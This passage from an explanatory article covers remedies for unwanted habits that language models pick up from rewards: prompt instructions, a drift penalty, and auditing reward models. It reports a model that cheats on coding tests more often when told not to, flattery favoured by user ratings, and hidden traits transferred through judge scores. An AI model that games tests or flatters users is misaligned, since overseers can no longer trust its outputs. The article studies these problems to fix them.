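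Some preferences may not be visible in the outputs at all, in which case a word filter would have nothing to remove. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a hidden trait from the scores a judge model gives it. In one test, two judges scored every output. When the researchers trained on the average of the two scores, which removed the difference between them, the trait no longer transferred, although the model changed as much overall. That difference made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance.

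Prompt instructions are the fastest remedy and the easiest to reverse. After employees noticed the goblins in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt never to mention goblins, gremlins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (Willison, 2026). OpenAI gave no figures on how well this worked. It did publish a command that lets users remove the instruction and "let the creatures run free", so the habit was evidently still in the network. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* calls the instruction a workaround.

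Such instructions can fail completely. In Zhao and colleagues' coding test, the trained model cheated in 53.6% of its answers when the prompt told it not to, compared with 41.8% when it had no system prompt.

As a remedy, the same group proposed adding a penalty during training when the model's answers without a system prompt drift from those it gave before training. In the goblin test with Qwen3-4B, this reduced goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% without weakening the habit under the training prompt. In the coding test, it reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt and kept most of the improvement in accuracy. The penalty can only preserve what the model already does, so any goblins or flattery already in its default answers will stay there.

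Auditing individual rewards addresses the problem closest to its source. OpenAI compared outputs with and without creatures and found a faulty reward that neither user ratings nor standard tests had revealed. But it started from a word it already suspected, after the habit had reached users. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to search for faulty rewards without such a clue. The method generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores, tests them on altered answers, and keeps those that hold up. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, it identified six features that the model might wrongly reward, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training on data built from such features made three reward models more resistant to these superficial cues.

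For the GPT-4o update, auditing each reward separately would have been only a first step. In the worked example, OpenAI would find that the primary reward favours candour by 0.3 and the ratings favour flattery by 0.5, but which answer scores higher overall depends on the weights. OpenAI would have had to score pairs of candid and flattering answers with the complete, weighted reward, and repeat the test whenever it added a signal. A program could also adjust the weights automatically, as BiPaRS does, but only with a measure of success that flattery cannot raise.
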